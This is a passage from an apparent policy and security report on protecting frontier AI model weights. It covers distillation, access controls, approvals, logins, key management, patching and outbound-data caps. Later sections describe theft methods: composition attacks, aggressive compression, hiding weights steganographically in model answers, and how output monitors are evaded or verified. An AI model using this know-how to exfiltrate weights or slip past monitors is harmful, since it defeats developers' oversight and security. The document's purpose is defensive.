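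The companies sent some requests directly and others through cloud providers or resellers that hid their identity. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When an American developer blocked one route, the companies' systems automatically switched to another. The agencies concluded that distillation made it significantly faster and cheaper to train a leading model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the allegation that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models.

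Distillation does not require a break-in, so none of the six defences in the example would stop it. In 2024, RAND's experts estimated that a standard state operation had only a 20–40% chance of succeeding at distillation, though they warned that this could change quickly. That estimate now looks too low, because the agencies have described several companies distilling models on a large scale.

Distillation's value as a substitute for stealing the weights is harder to judge. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch's narrower claim that it was "part of the reason" for their rapid progress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as American developers get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"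 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A distiller also has to pay for training and needs access to the original model's answers, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the original model, possibly before its release.

A rival can also benefit from leaked know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to a developer's training methods, including six they added specifically for methods. For example, a spy could read a researcher's screen in a café, or a former employee could describe a technique to a new employer. A few sentences may be enough to pass on a valuable idea. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit several of these routes, such as exposed passwords, and considered human intelligence gathering the most serious threat. A large state probably has the computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen method.

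Suppose the state in the example could get 60% of a model's value through distillation and leaked methods. Stealing the weights would then add only the remaining 40%, so every score against a state would fall to 40% of its earlier value.

| Defence | Original score against a state | Score after the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access, and two-person approval | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Logins that resist phishing | 9.0 | 3.6 |
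| Hardware isolation | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Tighter limits on suppliers | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Patching and fewer exposed systems | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Replacing weak public-key methods | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The order doesn't change, but the right budget might. A developer that paid for every defence scoring above 3 would now buy two instead of four. The 60% figure is invented. It would be much lower for an unreleased model that outsiders can't query, and lower for criminals, who usually can't afford to train a large model of their own. The argument for limited spending is therefore stronger for models that anyone can already use than for models that a developer keeps to itself.

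Counting the theft of methods as well as weights can also change the order. Better logins protect researchers' documents and messages, while hardware isolation mostly protects the weights. If the methods were worth as much to a rival as the weights, and better logins protected both equally well, the score for better logins against a state would double from 9 to 18. Better logins would then rank above access limits, while hardware isolation would stay at 5.7.

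### The order that follows

RAND generally recommends finishing one security level before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. It makes an exception for a developer that has to reach a high level within a few years, which should start on the slow measures early. Combined with the example, that advice suggests this order for a developer that keeps its weights mainly in the cloud and wants protection against states as well as criminals:

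1. Introduce logins that resist phishing, reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, and require a second person's approval.
2. Measure how much data the weight servers need to send, and cap the rest if the results support it.
3. Start designing hardware isolation while the first two steps are under way, beginning with the most capable unreleased models.
4. Limit what suppliers can reach, and remove or patch exposed systems.
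5. Replace weak public-key methods as suppliers make new ones available, without waiting for the other steps to finish.

A developer that runs its own data centre should move exposed systems up to the first step. One that worries only about criminals could postpone hardware isolation until it has dealt with its suppliers and exposed systems. If new evidence showed that states often use cryptanalysis, replacing weak public-key methods would belong in the first step too.

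## Building and testing the first defences

Every defence in that order has failed at some organisation, often because nobody had tested an exception to the rules. The CIA network from which the Vault 7 files leaked had passed the agency's own certification. While building each defence, a developer should therefore decide how to test it.

Many of the tests can use a decoy. The developer takes an openly published model of about the right size, such as Kimi K3, stores it under the same rules as its secret weights, and asks testers to try to steal it. If they succeed, they could probably have taken the real weights too, but the developer has lost nothing. A published model makes a better decoy than random numbers because testers can compress it, as a thief would.

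### Fewer copies and narrower access

Copies of weights accumulate as training programs save snapshots, researchers move weights to their own machines, and servers in several data centres load them. At SL2, RAND recommends moving every copy onto a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this.

At SL3, staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design. It is a first draft from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The weights would sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated network in a single building with only the machines that need direct access to them. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside the enclave, and every program would have to pass testing and be signed before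 it could run there.

These limits would have hindered Peter Williams, who copied exploits to a portable drive although his job seldom required the files. They offer no protection once a developer gives a partner the whole file, as Meta and Mistral did.

The developer has to choose how much to slow its researchers down. Thiergart and colleagues let quick experiments, including those that AI models write, run on confined machines outside the enclave. That suits a researcher who only needs the model's answers, but someone who studies the weights has to wait for a review.

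Even with narrow access, a thief can steal a model's weights by combining many small, permitted requests. A debugging tool that returns a million weights per request, at one request a second, would return all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's weights in about 32 days. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

To test for this, the developer can give someone an ordinary researcher's account and a month to rebuild the decoy with permitted tools. To test how well the security team finds stray copies, the developer can have another employee hide ten copies of the decoy in places such as old backups, then ask the team to search for them. If the team finds seven, it has probably missed about 30% of the real stray copies too, provided they are about as hard to find.

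### Two approvers who see the real action

Bybit's signers approved a false transaction because they all relied on the same website. Multi-party authorisation for weights needs a separate view for each approver:

1. An engineer requests an action in a short, fixed format that gives the file, the destination, the amount of data and an expiry time.
2. Each approver has a small device that does nothing else. It decodes the request and displays it in plain words.
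3. Both approvers sign that exact request on their devices.
4. The server that holds the weights checks the signatures and carries out only what the signed request describes.

DigiNotar lacked the last step, so its server signed certificates that nobody had approved.

An export request can follow a fixed format if it is as simple as "copy this file to that server until Friday", but not if it is a 400-line script. The developer therefore has to either ban exports by script or have someone review each script. It also has to decide what one person may do alone in an emergency. Binance lost time working out how to revoke access while it was being robbed, so it makes sense to require two people to release weights but only one to cut off access.

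Approvers may stop reading requests if nearly all are legitimate, and two approvers may conspire. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one approver from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The NIST guidance they build on suggests rotating approval duty to make conspiracy harder.

The simplest test is to plant false requests among the real ones. Even if the approvers reject all 20 planted requests, they could still miss up to 14% of such requests, by the formula used earlier for counts of zero. Testers should also change what an approver's ordinary computer displays, to check that the separate device still shows the true request. They should also ask an administrator to try to switch off the two-person rule without a second person.

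### Logins and the help desk

A second login step does not necessarily stop phishing. RAND describes a criminal service, costing $400 a month, that defeats common versions of this step. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by deceiving an employee, even though Uber used an authentication app.

A security key is a small device that makes a digital signature at each login. The signature covers the address of the website the browser is actually visiting, so a signature captured by a fake website is useless on the real one. There is also no code that a caller could trick the employee into reading out.

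The attacker can instead call the help desk and pose as an employee who has lost their key. A strict developer would replace keys only in person. A more lenient developer might call the employee back on a number already on file and have a colleague who knows them confirm the request on video. Replacing keys in person takes up working time, but giving everyone two keys at the start makes emergencies rarer.

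Security keys protect only the login. The attackers behind the Bybit theft took tokens from a laptop whose owner had already logged in, and Binance's attackers controlled an engineer's computer. Anthropic's hourly re-authentication limits how long a stolen token works, but an hour is enough to copy a weight file over a fast connection. A developer can also tie each token to one computer, but that doesn't help if the attacker controls that computer.

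Testers can phone the help desk with the kind of personal details a thief could find in a leaked staff list, and count how many resets they obtain. To test defences against stolen tokens, they can copy a token from a test laptop to another computer and see what it gives access to.

### Keys with limits on their use

DigiNotar's hardware security modules (HSMs) apparently never released a key, but one server could make them sign anything. An HSM also needs rules about who can use a key, for what purpose and how often. A daily limit on signatures reduces the damage if an attacker takes over the signing service.

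Limiting the frequency of requests helps less for weights, because a thief needs to decrypt the file only once. Which machine makes the request matters more. Before releasing the decryption key, the HSM can require attestation, a signed statement from the machine's chip that identifies the chip and the software it is running. Thiergart and colleagues also want each AI chip to have its own key store that the surrounding computer can't read, so the weights are readable only inside the chip.

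Counting requests is still useful as an alarm. If 500 servers each restart once a week, the HSM should receive about three requests an hour. A request that matches no scheduled restart is worth a phone call to investigate.

Developers face a difficult choice about whether a lost key should be recoverable. At SL5, RAND calls for keys with no back-up recovery route. This removes one way for a thief to get the key, but a mistake could make a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars permanently unreadable. At lower levels, a developer could split a recovery key among five people in different places, so that any three could restore it.

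These rules fail if one administrator can change them, so changing them should also require two people. A tester can take over an authorised server, alter one program on it and request the key. The HSM should refuse the request. The tester can also cut the HSM's power and check whether a copy of its log survives elsewhere, a test DigiNotar would have failed.

### Fast patches and isolated networks

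Attackers often exploit flaws in remote-access gateways within days of a patch's release, according to RAND. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST guide, that the time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack has also fallen steeply since 2018. Verizon found that a full fix takes a median of 43 days, which is far too slow for a gateway that faces the internet. A developer might allow two days to patch such systems and disconnect any that miss the deadline, though a service would then sometimes go down.

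Installing every update immediately is also risky. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious component, torchtriton, that reached users of PyTorch, a common library for building AI models. Urgent fixes for exposed systems should be installed quickly, but new versions of libraries that run alongside the weights should first run for a while on an isolated test machine.

Patches also have to reach computers that the security team may not think about. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software for which a patch had been available for more than two years. Keeping personal computers away from the weights avoids this problem.

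Network isolation helps even when no patch exists, which can be the case for years. In a study RAND cites, a zero-day typically stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after its discovery. The network in the SL5 draft has no outside connections. Servers that answer customers can't be cut off completely, but they can be separated from office systems and research machines.

Isolation usually fails through a connection that the network diagram leaves out. Guo and Tomlinson warn about the small management processors that let administrators restart and repair servers remotely. These processors run independently of the server's operating system and have their own network. An attacker who reaches that network may bypass all the barriers on the main network.

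Testers should plug a computer into each part of the network, including the management network, and compare what it can reach with the written list of permitted connections. This test would probably have exposed DigiNotar's firewall exceptions. The useful measure of patching is the time until the last exposed machine has the fix, since an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. To test its defences against zero-days without finding one, the developer can give testers a working account inside the network and see how far they get.

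### Caps on outbound data

A 2-terabyte weight file contains 16 trillion bits. The time needed to steal it is

time = size ÷ (compression factor × number of channels × speed of each channel)

| Speed of one channel | No compression | 4-fold compression | 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
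| 0.5 megabits a second | 1 year | 3 months | 23 days |

Ten channels would divide each of these times by ten. A cap of 0.5 megabits a second on each of ten servers, with 16-fold compression, would delay the thief by only about two days. The cap therefore has to apply to the site's total outbound traffic.

#### How much a thief could compress the weights

The 16-fold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs quickly, but a thief can compress much harder and then repair some of the damage with further training after the theft.

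Brown and colleagues divided a model's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry from a short list of standard groups. They repeated this for the remaining errors, then retrained the model. This compressed a 1.5-billion-weight model to 1.15 bits per weight, and its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

Two details make this result less alarming. First, the model also got noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, with its average error rising from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale. Second, in a test with a model of 7 billion weights, the score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although that model received much less retraining. The researchers also suggest that 160-fold compression might work for a model of 70 billion weights, but they based this on how closely the compressed numbers matched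 the originals and did not run full evaluations.

The 16-fold figure is also based on a starting size of 16 bits per weight, while Kimi K3's file already uses about four and a half. Compressing that file to 1.15 bits per weight would shrink it only about four-fold. A developer that plans for 16-fold compression is therefore being fairly cautious.

#### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A cap works best for a model with few users. If a thief could compress the weights 16-fold, the developer would have to limit the whole site's outgoing data to about 32 kilobits a second to make the theft take a year. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate the cap would allow about 11,000 users, enough for the staff of a large company. AI agents that write code all day would reach the cap much faster.

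A public service with 100 million users sends out about 3 terabytes of text a day, so a cap on outgoing data that allows this traffic cannot prevent theft of the weights by itself. However, a monitor that checks the format of outgoing data can force a thief to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography.

Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take for a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. They assume the attacker controls the model's server and receives the hidden data through fake accounts. The table uses their highest values, with 200,000 accounts and hidden data making up a tenth of each answer.

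| What the average user receives | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column is pessimistic, since compressing the small model almost this far cut its score from 56.5% to 48.4%. The paper also assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day, however fast the attacker works, which gives a six-month theft an 83% chance of going unnoticed. Still, the difference between the rows supports a simple precaution the paper recommends. The server that holds the language model's weights should send out only text, and separate machines should turn that text into speech or pictures.

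A checker can also look for data hidden in a model's output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works because a model picks each word partly with random numbers. A second, trusted server repeats the calculation with the same random numbers and should get almost the same words. If someone has changed words to carry a message, the two outputs no longer match.

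The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a careful thief can hide a little data in those differences. On a model of 30 billion weights, the method left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hiding data. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a site that sends out about 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief also used 16-fold compression, it would take about 12 days. The checking server has to be separate, because an attacker who controls it can approve anything.

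Another approach is to send fewer bits. Text compresses much better than weights, so a developer that compresses its model's answers can set a lower cap without affecting users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes putting the strongest model behind a weaker one. The weaker model writes the full reply and asks the stronger one questions that need only a few bits to answer.

#### Setting and testing the cap

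The cap on data transfers should be built into hardware, so that it still holds if an intruder takes over the software. Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware cap but have not yet decided how large it should be. They send larger transfers on encrypted drives, which an insider could steal. The cap might also make it impractical to train a model across several sites, because the computers at those sites have to exchange huge amounts of data.

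Even a site with no network connection can leak a little data, for example through its power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, written about inspections under a possible AI treaty, considers tolerating a few kilobits a second of leakage. At 5 kilobits a second, leaking 2 terabytes would take about a century, or six years with 16-fold compression. An inspector may worry about much smaller messages, but a developer protecting weights could probably accept that rate.

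Testers should check the cap by trying to send out the decoy, first whole, then compressed and split across customer answers, system logs, backups and the management network. The developer should record how much got out before an alarm sounded and how much more before somebody stopped it. RAND expects both automated and manual attempts of this kind at SL4.

A watermark can help after a theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in the weights to record where and when the developer had loaded that copy. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

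### Confidential computing and the attacks of 2025

Confidential computing shields the weights in a running server's memory, even from the server's administrators. Attestation lets the owner check this protection remotely before sending the decryption key. An administrator such as Edward Snowden could then run the server without being able to open its files.

In 2025, three research projects, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, defeated the protection in widely used Intel and AMD processors by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM needed about $50 of parts. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. By watching for repeats, the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations.

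With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one, and the owner will send it the weights. TEE.fail worked on newer servers with less than $1,000 of equipment, and the researchers also used it to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. These were implementation failures, because the underlying cipher was sound.

The Nvidia result was possible because the chips did not provide all of their own protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies on the neighbouring processor for part of its protection, and that manufacturers do not promise to stop physical attacks. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts every connection between the chips in a rack, according to VentureBeat. A buyer should still ask whether someone with access to the rack could extract an attestation key.

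All three attacks require someone to handle the machine, so confidential computing is much stronger in a guarded building than in a rented one where unknown technicians can open the racks. A developer short of computing power may have to choose between using a site it doesn't control and leaving some capacity unused. It could keep its most capable unreleased models on its own sites and run older ones elsewhere.

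Testing the hardware fully means giving a specialist laboratory a production server and several weeks to attack it. A cheaper test is to send the key server an attestation from a chip that the developer has marked as compromised. If the key server still releases the key, the protection fails however good the hardware is.

### How long a stolen encrypted copy stays valuable

A thief who takes encrypted weights may keep them, hoping to break the encryption later. But the copy quickly loses value if the cost of matching the model halves every eight months through better methods, as in the estimate cited earlier.

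| Years after the theft | Cost of matching a $200 million model |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million |
| 2 | $25 million |
| 5 | About $1.1 million |
| 10 | About $6,000 |

Encryption that holds for ten years therefore protects nearly all of a model's commercial value. The danger from misuse may last longer. A model that could help someone plan an attack could still do so ten years later, although by then similar models may be easy to get.

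A developer can avoid the doubts about public-key cryptography for stored weights by encrypting the file with AES and protecting the AES key with another AES key inside an HSM. For weights in transit, it can use a hybrid of ML-KEM and the larger curve P-384, since some cryptographers suspect that 256-bit curves are weak. Because the developer owns both ends of the connection, it can also load a shared secret by hand at each site. Someone who recorded the traffic would then have to both break the public-key methods and steal the secret to decrypt it.

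Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, at each end of a link between sites, so that a bug in one device would leave the other layer intact. The extra equipment costs money and adds another way for the link to fail. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether any long-distance link can resist the most capable states.

These protections can fail unnoticed if the machines use an older method. RAND describes attacks that force machines to do this, which work because many systems still support old versions. A tester can record the start of a connection to see which methods the machines use, then interfere with the connection and check that they disconnect instead of falling back to an older method.

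### Building to SL5 and what it costs

The task force behind the SL5 draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft's first version therefore covers measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, security features inside AI chips and a staff-vetting programme. A developer that waits until it needs these measures will be too late, because chip makers fix their designs years ahead.

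The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help and whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

A narrower design could come sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that only run finished models. They use data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. One diode can carry questions in while another carries answers out, so an intruder can't open an ordinary two-way connection to the machines inside. RAND concludes that developers could build such sites with proven technology.

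The new design is compatible with RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was not yet possible. It has fixed software, limited connections and few visitors, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its models every few weeks for millions of customers would find it hard to use.

The main public estimate of the cost is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study. Nevo proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites and then build full-scale ones for "tens of billions" of dollars. The estimate has no breakdown and seems to cover whole data centres, so it doesn't show how much more a secure site costs than an ordinary one.

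For comparison, the companies that run AI data centres were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The paper also points out that some protections are simpler and cheaper to include from the start. Because companies are building many sites now, each year of delay adds more that they would have to alter later or leave less secure.

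### What outside testers and auditors need to see

A developer tends to test the attacks it has already thought of, so it also needs outside testers. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite external red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. The team needs substantial funding, the system's design and code, and permission to act as an insider. Without inside access, it couldn't test the defences against insiders, the attackers that SL3 adds. Nevo proposes that the US government also attack the most important AI systems four times a year, using zero-days, physical break-ins and social engineering. These exercises would include advanced techniques from state operations, which Nevo thinks commercial testers can't replicate.

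An auditor has a different job, which is to establish whether the controls exist and keep working. The failures described in earlier sections suggest what to ask for:

- a dated list of everyone who can read or export weights, including executives and suppliers;
- every exception to the firewall and approval rules, with the name of the person who allowed it;
- logs that the people they describe cannot alter;
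- the results of failed tests, and proof that the developer repeated them after a repair.

A traditional audit examines a system at one moment. Guo and Tomlinson say AI data centres change too often for that, so auditors need continuous, automatic records.

Auditors also need a standard to measure against. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that data centres for leading AI models hold unusually valuable files and face capable states and sophisticated insiders. A certificate designed for ordinary data centres may therefore prove little about their security. Speakers at a workshop in July 2026 presented a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a US government framework, according to the agenda published by NIST (2026). Guo and Tomlinson describe the full government framework as still in progress.

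The new laws require more openness than security. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a required level of protection. Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that causes neither could go unreported.

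New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

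The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary but moves faster. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, after the auditors are hired. Unless their contracts give them access to live systems, the auditors may have to rely on documents alone to judge how well the weights are protected.
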